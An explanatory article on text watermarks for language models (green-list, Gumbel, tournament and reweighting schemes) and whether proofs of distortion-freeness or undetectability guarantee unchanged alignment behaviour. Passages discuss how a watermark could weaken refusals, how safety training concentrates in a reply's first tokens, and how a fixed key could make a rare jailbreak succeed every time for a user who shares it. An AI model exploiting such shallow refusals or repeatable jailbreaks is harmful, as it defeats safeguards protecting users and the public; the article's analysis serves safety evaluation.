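# Can text watermarks be proved neutral toward a language model's alignment?

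## What a text watermark is and what neutrality toward alignment means

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in the wording of machine-written text. The operator of a language model creates it by using a secret value, the watermark key, to steer the model's random word choices. Anyone with the key can later test a passage for the pattern, while readers without the key see ordinary prose.

Developers use alignment training to adjust a language model toward the responses people want, so that it answers truthfully, helps users and refuses dangerous requests. A watermark is alignment-neutral if it leaves this behavior unchanged, within some stated tolerance. Some watermarking schemes come with a proof that the model's output probabilities, averaged over all possible keys, stay exactly the same. That proof does not by itself show that the model's behavior stays the same, and whether anyone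 can prove a watermark neutral depends a good deal on what "unchanged" means.

### The European marking duty

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act has required providers of generative AI systems to mark their output in a machine-readable way, so that others can detect it as artificial. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, according to the European Commission's page *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. The requirement does not cover source code. Fines can reach 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide turnover.

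Providers may show that they comply by following the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). An image file can carry signed metadata about its origin, but free-form text cannot, so the Code relies on an imperceptible watermark for such text. Signatories must watermark any free-form passage longer than 200 tokens (the words and word fragments in which language models write), even though detection may be less reliable in such passages than in very long text. Their marking must also be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable. These four requirements all concern marking and detection. For example, a provider must measure how often its detector errs on texts of different lengths. None of the four requires a provider to check whether the watermarked model still refuses the requests it refused before.

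The provider section of the Code had 103 signatories by 18 November 2026, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI (European Commission, 2026). Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists nineteen Claude models with text watermarks. The watermarks apply worldwide, and the company says they do not affect quality. When Google signed in July, Massin (2026) pointed to the company's own watermarking technology, SynthID, in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*. OpenAI's marking efforts focused mainly on images and audio as of August (Axios, *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection*).

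### How a model picks a token, and how a key can steer it

A language model writes one token at a time. From the prompt and the tokens so far, the network computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, which typically holds 50,000 or more. The softmax function turns the logits l into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(lₖ) / Σᵢ exp(lᵢ)

A sampler then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Operators can divide the logits by a number called the temperature before converting them to probabilities. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the most likely tokens, and at temperature zero the sampler always takes the most likely one.

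A watermark's room to steer the draw depends on the entropy of the distribution, a measure of how uncertain the next token is. In bits, the entropy is H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ. With a vocabulary of four tokens, it reaches its maximum of 2 bits when each token has a probability of 25 percent. If one token has 97 percent and the other three have 1 percent each, it falls to about 0.24 bits. After "Barack", the next token is almost certainly "Obama", so the entropy is close to zero.

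A detector has to reconstruct the steering later from the text alone. Watermarking schemes make this possible with a pseudorandom function, a keyed function whose outputs no efficient test can distinguish from random numbers without the key. The function's input is the context window, which here means the few tokens just before the next one. The same key and window always give the same number, and changing either gives a number that looks unrelated. During generation, this number influences the choice of the next token. The key holder can check a text without the prompt or the model by recomputing the number for each window and testing whether the tokens fit these numbers better than expected by chance.

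### The green list

The best-known scheme of this kind is KGW, which Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues introduced in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). At every step, a pseudorandom number splits the vocabulary into a green list, which holds a fraction γ of all tokens, and a red list, which holds the rest. The sampler adds a constant δ to the logit of each green token, applies softmax and draws a token as usual. In the original version, the split depends only on the preceding token. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) generalises this to a window of h tokens.

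Adding δ multiplies the odds of any green token against any red one by exp(δ), which is about 7.4 when δ = 2. With half the toy vocabulary green and a flat starting distribution, any one key raises each green token from 25 to 44 percent and lowers each red token to 6 percent. Different keys make different tokens green, but because the four tokens start out equal, each token's probability averaged over keys is still 25 percent.

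The peaked distribution behaves differently. The most likely token's probability rises from 97 to 98.7 percent if the token is green and falls to 86 percent if it is red. The two cases are equally likely, so its average probability over keys is about 92.4 percent, while that of each rare token rises from 1 percent to about 2.5 percent. KGW counts as a biased watermark because averaging over keys does not remove these shifts.

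Detection comes down to counting. In a passage of T tokens by a writer who knows nothing of the lists, about γT tokens will be green. The detector compares the actual count G with that expectation:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest a threshold of z = 4, which unwatermarked text should exceed about three times in 100,000. They tested the scheme on 200-token passages generated by OPT-1.3B, a small open model, with γ = 0.5 and δ = 2. The passages averaged 159.5 green tokens, compared with the 100 expected by chance, which gives a z-score of about 8.4. The threshold was exceeded in 98.4 percent of passages.

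Other schemes leave the model's probabilities alone and change only the source of the random numbers. An ordinary sampler gets these numbers from the computer's random number generator, while these schemes compute them with the keyed pseudorandom function and use them to draw from the model's own distribution. The Gumbel watermark, devised by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, works this way, and so can tournament sampling, the method behind Google's SynthID-Text. *BiMark* (2025) does use green lists, but it determines them by a coin flip and reweights the tokens so that the bias cancels. *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (Verma, Phan and Trivedi, 2025) defines the formal property, distortion-freeness, as the requirement that for every prompt x and response y, the average of P(y | x, ξ) over keys ξ equals the original P(y | x).

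### Why a watermark might disturb alignment

Verma and colleagues measure alignment by three behaviours. Truthfulness is the rate of correct answers to questions such as which animals can add numbers as well as humans. Safety is the rate at which a model avoids harmful output. The third is helpfulness without needless refusal, which they test with harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. Safety scores mean little without this third measure, since a model that refused everything would score perfectly. A watermark could make a model more likely to comply with harmful requests ("guard attenuation") or to refuse harmless ones ("guard amplification").

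Alignment training adjusts a model's output probabilities, and a watermark intervenes after that training is over. The hash splits the vocabulary into red and green lists without regard to meaning, so in a reply to a dangerous request, "authorities" may land on the red list and "detonate" on the green one. Verma and colleagues suggest that in some models the tokens that matter for safety fall on the red list more often than others do. A properly pseudorandom split favours no token, so this cannot be true across all keys, but it could happen by accident under one fixed key if a handful of contexts keep recurring.

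The toy example also shows a more systematic effect. On average over keys, the green list moves probability from a strongly favoured token to rare alternatives. This makes compliance a little more likely where the model almost always starts a refusal, and an unneeded refusal a little more likely where it almost always helps.

Small changes at the start of a reply may matter most. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that safety training had mainly altered the probabilities of the first few output tokens. On a set of 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1 percent of the time. The same model without alignment training gave harmful answers to 68.6 percent of the instructions, but to only 2.1 percent when the researchers started its reply with "I apologize, but I cannot". Both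 models are old and small, but *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) and *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describe current safety training this way. Both take the idea from the earlier work, so they add less support than independent findings would.

This arithmetic does not apply to distortion-free schemes, which add no δ. Verma and colleagues also measured shifts in behaviour under one such scheme, the Gumbel watermark, but these shifts do not necessarily contradict the proof.

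### Four senses of neutrality

"The watermark does not change the model's behaviour" can mean any of the following:

- Neutral on average over keys: if the operator drew a fresh key at random, each response would have the same probability as under the original model.
- Neutral under the deployed key: the model behaves as before with the one key that the operator actually uses.
- Neutral over many queries: a whole series of responses under one key looks like a series from the original model, including how the responses vary among themselves.
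- Neutral on a benchmark: a test of the watermarked and the original model finds no difference that exceeds the noise.

These differ whenever a model's decision to refuse depends on random sampling, as it often does. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, ran 876 harmful prompts five times each, with different random seeds, on four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. At temperature 1.0, the verdict (refused, partly complied or complied) changed between seeds for 12.6 percent of prompts on the most consistent model and 23.6 percent on the least consistent. Part of that variation is measurement error. At temperature zero, where the sampler makes no random choices, 4.9 to 12 percent of verdicts still changed because of rounding differences in the hardware and inconsistency in the AI judge that labelled the responses.

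Suppose a model refuses some borderline request 90 percent of the time, and the watermark uses the key and the prompt to determine the entire response, as the plain Gumbel watermark does when its seed stays the same. Nine keys in ten then produce a refusal, so the refusal rate averaged over keys is still 90 percent, as the proof guarantees. But the operator has only one key, and under that key the model either always refuses this request or never does.

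Such accidents tend to cancel out over a large and varied set of requests, as long as the pseudorandom numbers differ from one request to the next, but they do not cancel for any single request. If a company is worried about one particular recipe for a toxin, an average over keys it never deployed would do little to reassure it.

The two models also differ when a user repeats a request. Someone who puts the same request to the original model ten times has a 65 percent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of getting at least one compliant answer. If the key fixes the response, that chance is 10 percent, averaged over keys, and when one attempt succeeds, all ten do. Whether this makes the model safer is debatable, but its behaviour is different, even though each response on its own has the right distribution. A stricter standard is undetectability, which Verma and colleagues take from Miranda Christ, Sam Gunn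 and Or Zamir. It requires that no efficient test can tell the watermarked model from the original without the key, even after many queries, each chosen in light of earlier answers.

Benchmarks measure sampled responses, so their results vary by chance. If a model refuses each of 500 requests with a probability of 90 percent, two runs without a watermark will typically differ by about two percentage points. Finding a gap of that size after adding a watermark, or finding no gap, is therefore weak evidence of whether the watermark changed the model's behavior. Larsen found that with Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 1.0, a single response matched the verdict from repeated sampling only 90.3 percent of the time. A biased watermark with a small δ may therefore pass a benchmark even though it provably changes the probabilities. A distortion-free watermark may also fail with the key the testers used,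 even if its proof is correct, because the proof concerns the average over keys. To test that claim, they would have to repeat the benchmark with many freshly drawn keys.

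## How keyed sampling keeps the model's token probabilities

Many procedures can use random numbers to choose tokens and still give each token exactly the probability the model assigned it. A distortion-free watermark needs one in which the random numbers leave a trace in the chosen token. The proofs that such procedures preserve the model's probabilities are short, and each one concerns the choice of a single token.

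### The Gumbel watermark

Aaronson, who usually works on quantum computing, began a year's leave at OpenAI in 2022. He recalls in *Anthropic’s LLM watermarking* that he worked out a watermarking scheme that fall, and that Hendrik Kirchner of OpenAI then implemented and tested it. He gave his first public account of the work at OpenAI in November 2022, in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*.

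Suppose the model gives token i the probability pᵢ. The Gumbel watermark then picks the next token as follows:

1. Hash the watermark key together with the context window to get a seed.
2. From the seed, compute a number rᵢ between 0 and 1 for every token i in the vocabulary.
3. Raise each rᵢ to the power 1/pᵢ.
4. Output the token with the largest result.

Raising a number below 1 to a high power shrinks it. A token with a probability of 50 percent has its number squared, while a token with a probability of 1 percent has its number raised to the power 100, which reduces even 0.99 to about 0.37. Improbable tokens therefore win only when their numbers are very close to 1. Winning tokens of any probability tend to have high numbers, and a detector that can recompute the numbers checks for this.

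If a vocabulary has two tokens with p = (0.9, 0.1) and the hash produces r = (0.5, 0.95), the first token scores 0.5^(1/0.9), about 0.463, and the second scores 0.95^10, about 0.599. The second token is chosen because its score is higher, even though the model gave the first token nine times the probability.

To see that such upsets happen exactly as often as they should, take logarithms. The token with the largest rᵢ^(1/pᵢ) is also the token with the smallest value of

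Tᵢ = −ln(rᵢ) / pᵢ

In the example these values are 0.770 and 0.513. If rᵢ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, then −ln(rᵢ) exceeds t exactly when rᵢ is below e^(−t), which has probability e^(−t). So Tᵢ exceeds t with probability e^(−pᵢt). This means Tᵢ is exponential with rate pᵢ, like the waiting time for an event that happens pᵢ times per minute on average.

The tokens are thus in a race, and the shortest waiting time wins. For token i to win at time t, its own event must happen at t and all the others must happen later. The probability density of that outcome is

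pᵢ e^(−pᵢt) × Πⱼ≠ᵢ e^(−pⱼt) = pᵢ e^(−t)

where the exponents combine because all the probabilities add up to 1. Integrating over t from zero to infinity gives pᵢ, so token i wins with exactly the probability that the model gave it.

We can check this directly with two tokens whose probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. The second token wins when r₂¹⁰ is larger than r₁^(1/0.9), which means r₂ is larger than r₁^(1/9). If r₁ is 0.5, r₂ must exceed 0.926, which has a 7.4 percent chance. In general the chance is 1 − r₁^(1/9), which falls as r₁ rises. Its average over all r₁ is 1 − 9/10, or 10 percent.

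The scheme is named after the Gumbel distribution, which appears in an equivalent form of the race. The quantity −ln(−ln rᵢ) follows this distribution, and the winner of the race is also the token with the largest sum of ln(pᵢ) and this Gumbel noise. Logits differ from log-probabilities by the same constant for every token, so a sampler can add the noise directly to the logits. Statisticians knew this "Gumbel-max trick" long before text watermarking, and Aaronson made the noise reproducible.

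Aaronson never published a paper on the scheme. Fu (2024) notes in *Theory Proofs for Aaronson's LLM Water Mark Method* that Aaronson's slides contained no proofs and that Pierre Fernandez and colleagues later supplied a proof. OpenAI did not deploy the scheme. According to Aaronson, its leadership worried mostly that customers would dislike watermarking and switch to a competitor that did not use it.

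### Intervals

There are simpler ways to turn random numbers into tokens. Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models*, define distortion-freeness for a single token rather than a whole response. A decoder, meaning a rule Γ that turns a random input ξ and a distribution μ into a token, has this property if

P(Γ(ξ, μ) = y) = μ(y)

for every distribution μ and every token y. The probability is over the random input ξ. Nothing in the definition refers to language, so a rule that meets it works for any model, any prompt and any point in the text. In particular, it keeps the probabilities that alignment training has produced without "knowing" which tokens matter for safety.

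Their first decoder uses inverse-transform sampling. It arranges the tokens in some order along a line from 0 to 1 and gives each a stretch as long as its probability. It then draws a number u uniformly between 0 and 1 and outputs the token whose stretch contains u. In the two-token example, the first token covers 0 to 0.9 and the second covers the rest, so u = 0.95 selects the second. The method provably keeps the model's token probabilities because u falls on each stretch with a probability equal to its length.

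This proof works for any order of the vocabulary, but detection depends on the order because a high u goes with a token late in it. To use this correlation without knowing the model's probabilities, the operator shuffles the vocabulary and shares the shuffled order with the detector. Kuditipudi and colleagues proved the theorem for an arbitrary order, so they could reuse one random order for every token in their experiments to save computation. Their other decoder chooses the token with the smallest −ln(rᵢ)/pᵢ, as Aaronson's does, but takes the rᵢ from a long random list instead of hashing the preceding tokens.

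The undetectable watermark of Christ, Gunn and Zamir rewrites the model's vocabulary in binary and then uses the interval method with only two possible tokens. *MirrorMark* (Jiang, Kordi Boroujeny and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same two-token sampler, which outputs 1 if u is below the probability of 1, and 0 otherwise. To make the watermark carry a message, such as the model's identity, it uses u to encode one value of a bit and 1 − u to encode the other. If u is uniform between 0 and 1, so is 1 − u, and the token probabilities don't change. The same method works on the random numbers in the Gumbel watermark and in tournament sampling. The proof holds for any transformation that keeps the random numbers uniform.

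### Reweighted lists

In both the Gumbel watermark and the interval method, the random numbers fully determine the token once they are fixed. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Unbiased Watermark for Large Language Models*, describe each key as replacing the model's distribution with one that puts all the probability on a single token. Reweighting schemes make a smaller change. They use the key to raise some probabilities and lower others, as KGW does with its green list, and then draw the token with ordinary randomness. Unlike KGW, they choose the changes to cancel on average.

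The best-known designs of this type are γ-reweight, by Zhengmian Hu and colleagues, and DiPmark, a generalisation of it by Yihan Wu and colleagues. In DiPmark, the key shuffles the vocabulary, and the tokens again lie along a line from 0 to 1 in the shuffled order. The scheme removes all probability between 0 and a chosen α, leaves the middle unchanged, and doubles the probability between 1 − α and 1. Setting α = 0.5 leaves no middle part and gives γ-reweight.

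Suppose p = (0.9, 0.1) and α = 0.5. If the 0.9 token comes first, it loses the stretch from 0 to 0.5, and its remaining 0.4 doubles to 0.8. If it comes second, the other token lies entirely in the deleted half, and the 0.9 token rises to 1. The two orders are equally likely, so its average probability is 0.9. The general proof also pairs each order with its reverse. Reversing an order moves each point x on the line to 1 − x, and the weights at x and 1 − x add up to 2. Every order is as likely as its reverse, so the average weight at each point is 1.

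Chen and colleagues treated the search for schemes that preserve the model's average token probabilities as an optimisation problem. In their simplest example, a fixed red list has 30 percent of the probability and a green list has 70 percent, and the key selects one of two new distributions with equal chance. To preserve the average, the red list's two new probabilities must add up to 60 percent and the green list's to 140 percent. Under these conditions, the signal is strongest when the red list has 60 percent in one distribution and zero in the other. Their method, MCmark, extends this to more than two lists.

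The example also shows that a provably unbiased scheme can greatly change the token probabilities at a single step. If the model's usual refusal opens with a red token, one setting of the key doubles the chance of that opening and the other makes it impossible. KGW is biased, but because its δ is finite, it never rules out a token entirely.

### Tournament sampling

Google DeepMind announced a text watermark for its Gemini models in May 2024, in *Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID*. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) described the watermark, SynthID-Text, in full in *Nature* that October, and the company released the tool as open source at the same time.

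The *Nature* paper divides a watermark into three parts: a generator of random seeds, a sampling algorithm and a scoring function for detection. The seed generator hashes the key with the preceding tokens (four in the paper's experiments), as Aaronson and Kirchner, and later Kirchenbauer and colleagues, had already done. The sampling algorithm is new and runs a knockout tournament among candidate tokens.

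The simplest version of the tournament has a single match. The sampler draws two candidates independently from the model's distribution, so both may be the same token. A pseudorandom function then gives every token x in the vocabulary a score g(x) of 0 or 1, with equal probability. The candidate with the higher score becomes the next token, and the sampler breaks ties at random.

A full tournament repeats this over several rounds, each with its own set of scores. With three rounds, the sampler draws eight candidates and pairs them off. It then pairs the four winners in a second round and the remaining two in a third.

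The single match has a simple formula. Let q be the total probability of all tokens with score 1, so that q = Σ g(y)p(y). A token x with score 1 can win in two ways:

- It meets an opponent with score 0 and wins outright. Either of the two candidates can be x, so this has probability 2p(x)(1 − q).
- Both candidates have score 1, and x is the one that survives the tie. This has probability p(x)q.

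Together these give p(x)(2 − q). A token with score 0 can win only a tie against another token with score 0, which has probability p(x)(1 − q). Both cases fit one expression, which Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks*, use for their own scheme:

p′(x) = p(x) [1 + g(x) − Σ g(y)p(y)]

Each score is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so g(x) averages ½. The sum is a weighted average of such scores, so it also averages ½. The bracket therefore averages 1, and p′(x) averages p(x).

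With p = (0.9, 0.1), only four score patterns are possible. The table gives the first token's probability under each one, for the normal match and for a match among three candidates.

| Score of first token | Score of second token | Two candidates | Three candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.729 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.900 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.900 |
| Average | | 0.90 | 0.882 |

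When the first token has the higher score, it loses a two-candidate match only if both candidates are the second token, which happens 1 percent of the time. When it has the lower score, it wins only if both candidates are the first token, which happens 81 percent of the time. When the scores are equal, the match leaves the tokens' probabilities unchanged.

### Why two candidates and not three

Dathathri and colleagues show that the tournament preserves token probabilities with exactly two candidates per match and distorts them with more. This happens because scores are assigned to tokens, so two copies of the same token always have the same score.

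Suppose a match has three candidates, two copies of token A and one of token B. Picking one of the three uniformly at random would select A two-thirds of the time. But if the scores of A and B differ, each token is equally likely to have the higher one, so A wins only half the time despite its second copy. Common tokens are duplicated far more often than rare ones, so they lose probability to the rare ones.

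A match between two candidates does not have this problem. If both are the same token, that token wins whatever its score, and if they differ, each wins half of the time, as if the sampler had picked one at random. The argument also holds when scores are not limited to 0 and 1. *On the Empirical Power of Goodness-of-Fit Tests in Watermark Detection* (He, Shang and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which scores vary continuously between 0 and 1, so ties do not occur. The first token then has a probability of 0.99 if its score is higher and 0.81 if its score is lower, and the average is again 0.9.

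With three candidates, the average falls to 0.882. If the first token opens a refusal and the second opens an answer, the chance of answering rises from 10 to 11.8 percent, averaged over keys. A second round of three-candidate matches raises it to 13.3 percent. KGW produces the same kind of shift, although the tournament has no δ. The *Nature* paper describes this setting as an option for operators who want a stronger watermark and accept some loss of quality. To tell whether a product's SynthID-Text watermark is distortion-free, one therefore needs to know the number of candidates. According to the paper, the company put the non-distortionary version into Gemini.

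### Why more rounds preserve the average

Dathathri and colleagues generally use 30 rounds because each one gives the detector more evidence, though later rounds add less as the tournament uses up the available entropy. Literally running a 30-round tournament would require 2³⁰ candidates, more than a billion, for every token. The sampler can avoid this by applying the formula for p′ to the whole vocabulary once per round, then drawing one token from the final distribution. On Gemma 7B, a small open Google model, 30 rounds raised the time per token from 15.527 to 15.615 milliseconds, or 0.57 percent. The Gumbel watermark raised it by 0.26 percent.

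The token distribution still averages to p after any number of rounds. The second round uses new scores, so its output averages to p′, whatever distribution p′ the first round produces. Since p′ averages to p over the first round's scores, the output after two rounds also averages to p. The same reasoning applies to every later round.

However, the rounds need independent scores. If the second round reused the first round's scores, the first token in the example would have a probability of 0.9999 in the best case and 0.6561 in the worst, and the average over all four patterns would drop to 0.864. Two rounds with the same scores are in effect a single match among four candidates, so they have the bias of a match with too many candidates.

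Independent rounds can use different keys. Feng and colleagues divide 30 rounds between two keys. The first key's scores depend only on a short stretch of preceding text, so its signal survives edits. The second key's scores depend on everything written so far, so a change breaks its signal from that point on. A text that shows the first signal without the second was probably edited after the model wrote it. Because every round is unbiased and independent of the others, the model's probabilities stay the same on average however the designer divides the rounds.

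The distribution does change under any particular key, and it changes more with every round. After two rounds with independent scores, the first token's probability can lie anywhere from 65.6 to 99.99 percent, depending on the key. With unlimited rounds, it would approach 1 for nine keys in ten and 0 for the rest, so the key would determine the token, as in the Gumbel watermark. A short tournament leaves part of the choice to ordinary randomness. Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024) described the watermark as influencing the choice among equally likely words, but neither the theorem nor the algorithm requires the words to be equally likely. A tournament can replace a token at 90 percent with one at 10 percent, as the Gumbel watermark did in the worked draw.

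Aaronson describes SynthID as based on the Gumbel scheme, and Anthropic's watermark for Claude as based on SynthID. SynthID's tournament sampling borrows the Gumbel scheme's hashed context window and the idea of changing only the source of randomness. But SynthID's sampling rule is different and has its own proof, so a result about one scheme under a fixed key may not hold for the other.

### Fresh random numbers at a single token

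All of these proofs start from a given distribution p, with the prompt and the text so far fixed. They average over the random numbers used to choose the next token and show that every token keeps its original probability. This applies to a real system only if p is the right distribution and the numbers are as random as the proof assumes.

In the *Nature* paper, p is the distribution after the operator has applied the temperature and any truncation, such as top-k sampling, which keeps only the k most likely tokens. The watermark preserves this distribution, which the system would have sampled from at the same settings without a watermark. It needs a temperature above zero and, with top-k, at least two remaining tokens, because otherwise only one token can be chosen. An operator who raised the temperature from zero to use a watermark would change the model's behaviour, and the theorem would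 not cover that change.

The proofs also assume truly random numbers, while a deployed watermark computes its numbers with a pseudorandom function. This makes the equality with p approximate, but the error is too small for any practical test to find. If the token frequencies, averaged over keys, differed noticeably from p, anyone could run the sampler on numbers from an unknown source, count the tokens, and tell whether the numbers were pseudorandom or truly random. That would contradict the definition of a pseudorandom function, whose output no efficient test can distinguish from truly random numbers.

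Freshness is the harder condition to meet. The numbers must be unrelated to everything that produced p, including the earlier tokens of the same text. A hash of the context window meets this condition only while each window is new. If a window repeats under the same key, so do the numbers. If p is (0.9, 0.1) both times, the Gumbel watermark picks the second token both times with probability 10 percent, while an ordinary sampler does so with probability 1 percent.

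This explains why papers appear to disagree about Aaronson's scheme. He and colleagues call it the first unbiased watermark, whereas Kuditipudi and colleagues write that it is not distortion-free. He and colleagues are describing the sampling rule, which is unbiased for any single token with fresh numbers. Kuditipudi and colleagues are describing whole texts, in which hashing the preceding tokens can produce the same numbers again. Dathathri and colleagues complain that researchers have used "non-distortionary" for several different properties, and they rank these from weakest to strongest. The two-candidate theorem establishes the weakest, single-token non-distortion. To extend it to one or more complete responses, they must turn off the watermark wherever a context window repeats.

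## What the proofs guarantee about behaviour

The weakest proofs show that a watermark preserves the distribution of each individual token. Stronger proofs extend this to a complete response, to several responses under the same key, or to as many responses as anyone could collect and analyse in practice. What a proof implies for alignment depends on which of these it covers.

Let P(y | x) be the probability that the original model answers prompt x with response y, and let Pₖ(y | x) be the corresponding probability when the watermark runs with key k.

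### One token, then one response

Kordi Boroujeny, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Bit Distortion-Free Watermarking for Large Language Models*, define distortion-freeness one token at a time, as the proofs for the individual sampling methods do. Complete responses then follow by multiplication, because the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If independent random numbers drive every choice, the average of the product over keys equals the product of the averages. For every prompt and response, this gives the equality by which Verma and colleagues define distortion-freeness:

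Eₖ[Pₖ(y | x)] = P(y | x)

where Eₖ is the average over keys. Wang and Shang (2025), in *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata*, arrive at the same equation from a guessing game. An adversary who can query the original model as often as it likes receives one text and must guess whether the text carries a watermark. They prove that the equation holds exactly when no adversary can do better than a coin flip. The result doesn't depend on steering individual tokens. *Distortion-Free Semantic Watermarks for Black-Box Generative Models* (2026) proves the equation for a scheme that generates several candidate outputs and never touches the model's token probabilities.

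The consequence for alignment takes one line. Let R(x, y) be any score for a response, such as a reward model's rating, or simply 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for anything else. Then

Eₖ[Σ Pₖ(y | x) R(x, y)] = Σ Eₖ[Pₖ(y | x)] R(x, y) = Σ P(y | x) R(x, y)

with each sum running over all responses y. The left side is the expected score of a watermarked response, averaged over keys, and the right side is the expected score without a watermark. The score must not depend on the key, but otherwise it can be anything. Nobody even needs to be able to compute it, so the equation also covers questions such as whether a recipe in the response would really produce a toxin. It extends to the average score on a benchmark too, because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, even if responses under one key resemble each other.

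An average over keys can hide large differences between individual keys. Suppose a watermark has only two keys, A and B, and a reward model scores a refusal 0.8, a safe partial answer 1 and a harmful answer 0.

| | Refusal | Safe partial answer | Harmful answer | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70% | 20% | 10% | 0.76 |
| Key A | 90% | 10% | 0% | 0.82 |
| Key B | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0.70 |
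| Average of A and B | 70% | 20% | 10% | 0.76 |

This watermark is single-response distortion-free. Yet an operator who happens to draw key B doubles the rate of harmful answers.

### Several responses under one key

Golowich and Moitra (2025), in *Edit Distance Robust Watermarks via Indexing Pseudorandom Codes*, give an example that shows how weak the single-response guarantee can be. The original model outputs n random bits. The key is also n random bits, and the watermarked model answers every request with the key itself. Every string is equally likely to be the key, so a single output has exactly the same distribution as one from the original model. But the watermarked model repeats that output every time, whereas two outputs of the original model match with probability 2⁻ⁿ.

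A chatbot whose key fixes its answer to every prompt has the same defect. A jailbreak that otherwise works one time in a hundred would either always work or never work, and a user who found one that always works could share it with everyone else.

Real schemes can come fairly close to this. The method of Kuditipudi and colleagues stores a long list of random numbers and starts reading it at a random position for each response. Golowich and Moitra point out that, once the list is fixed, the starting position determines the response. A list with 10,000 positions therefore allows at most 10,000 different responses to a prompt, and a user can expect a repeat after about a hundred attempts.

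A many-response guarantee rules this out up to a stated number of responses, K. For any prompts x₁ to x_K, the probability of receiving the responses y₁ to y_K, averaged over keys, must equal

P(y₁ | x₁) × P(y₂ | x₂) × … × P(y_K | x_K)

Any score computed from K responses together then has the same expected value with or without the watermark. Such scores include whether at least one of ten attempts gets a harmful answer, and how much the answers vary. The guarantee also covers conversations in which each prompt depends on earlier replies.

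The two-key watermark fails this test at K = 2. If a user makes the same request twice, the original model gives two harmful answers 1 percent of the time. The watermarked model never does so under key A and does so 4 percent of the time under key B, an average of 2 percent.

Every watermark that keeps no record of earlier responses must fail to meet an exact two-response guarantee. Let h be the original model's rate of harmful answers to some request and hₖ the rate under key k. A single-response guarantee makes the average of hₖ over keys equal h, and an exact two-response guarantee would make the average of hₖ² equal h². The variance of hₖ over keys would then be h² − h² = 0, so the rate would be the same under every key. The same argument applies to any other set of responses, including those a detector would flag, so the detector would flag watermarked responses no more often than the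 original model's.

An exact guarantee for several responses therefore requires some form of memory. Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023), in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, note that a long list of random values can provide this guarantee as the key, if the system uses each value only once. Their binary scheme uses one random number per bit. GPT-4's vocabulary of 100,277 tokens needs about 17 bits per token, so a response of 1,000 tokens would use 17,000 numbers and a million such responses would use 17 billion. The detector would also have to search the whole list. Christ and Gunn (2024), in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, put the running time of a detector that compares a text with each of ℓ stored seeds at ℓ times the square of the text's length.

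A watermark with a short key cannot have an exact guarantee that holds for unlimited responses. Christ, Gunn and Zamir prove that a tester with unlimited computing power can expose any working watermark from a moderate number of responses. The tester tries every possible key and looks for one whose detector flags unusually many of the responses. A 128-bit key would require 2¹²⁸ attempts, far more than any computer could make. A useful guarantee for unlimited responses therefore has to assume a limit on the tester's computing power.

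### Undetectability

The definition by Christ, Gunn and Zamir does this. A tester D has access to two systems and may send them any prompts, choosing each in light of the earlier answers. One system is always the original model. The other is either the original model again or the watermarked model with a random key. D ends by outputting 0 or 1. The scheme is undetectable if every D that runs in polynomial time satisfies

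|Pr[D = 1 | original and original] − Pr[D = 1 | original and watermarked]| ≤ negl(λ)

The difference on the left is called D's advantage. The security parameter λ is roughly the key length in bits. Polynomial time means that D's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of λ, and negl(λ) is a quantity that eventually shrinks faster than 1 divided by any fixed power of λ. Some later work, including *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (2026), makes this requirement part of the definition of a watermark.

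An undetectable watermark may slightly change the distribution of even a single response, as long as no efficient test can notice, so undetectability is not strictly stronger than exact single-response distortion-freeness. Golowich and Moitra acknowledge this in a footnote but consider undetectability stronger for all practical purposes, since everything people do with a model's output runs on real computers. Wang and Shang write that every undetectable scheme is distortion-free, which is correct because their definition of distortion-freeness also ignores negligible differences.

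*Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (Fairoze, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses "distortion-free" for a property very close to undetectability, to avoid confusion with public detection. Its proof assumes that every block of a certain length contains a minimum amount of randomness. A stock refusal that a model words almost identically each time would violate this assumption, so the proof might not cover responses that a safety team cares about. Christ, Gunn and Zamir's definition makes no exception for text with little randomness, and their scheme satisfies it for any model and any prompt.

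### From undetectability to alignment neutrality

Christ and Gunn write that undetectability rules out an observable loss in any quality metric that a computer can evaluate efficiently. Harmful compliance is one such metric, and the argument runs as follows:

1. The watermark is undetectable, so no efficient tester without the key has more than a negligible advantage.
2. A safety evaluation is efficient and does not use the key.
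3. Suppose the evaluation finds a non-negligible difference in harmful compliance between the original and the watermarked model.
4. Then the evaluation can serve as a tester. It draws a request from the benchmark, sends it to the unknown system, passes the answer to a judge and outputs 1 if the judge finds harmful compliance.
5. This tester outputs 1 with probability h for the original model and with the average of hₖ for the watermarked one. Its advantage is the difference between the two, which is non-negligible by step 3.
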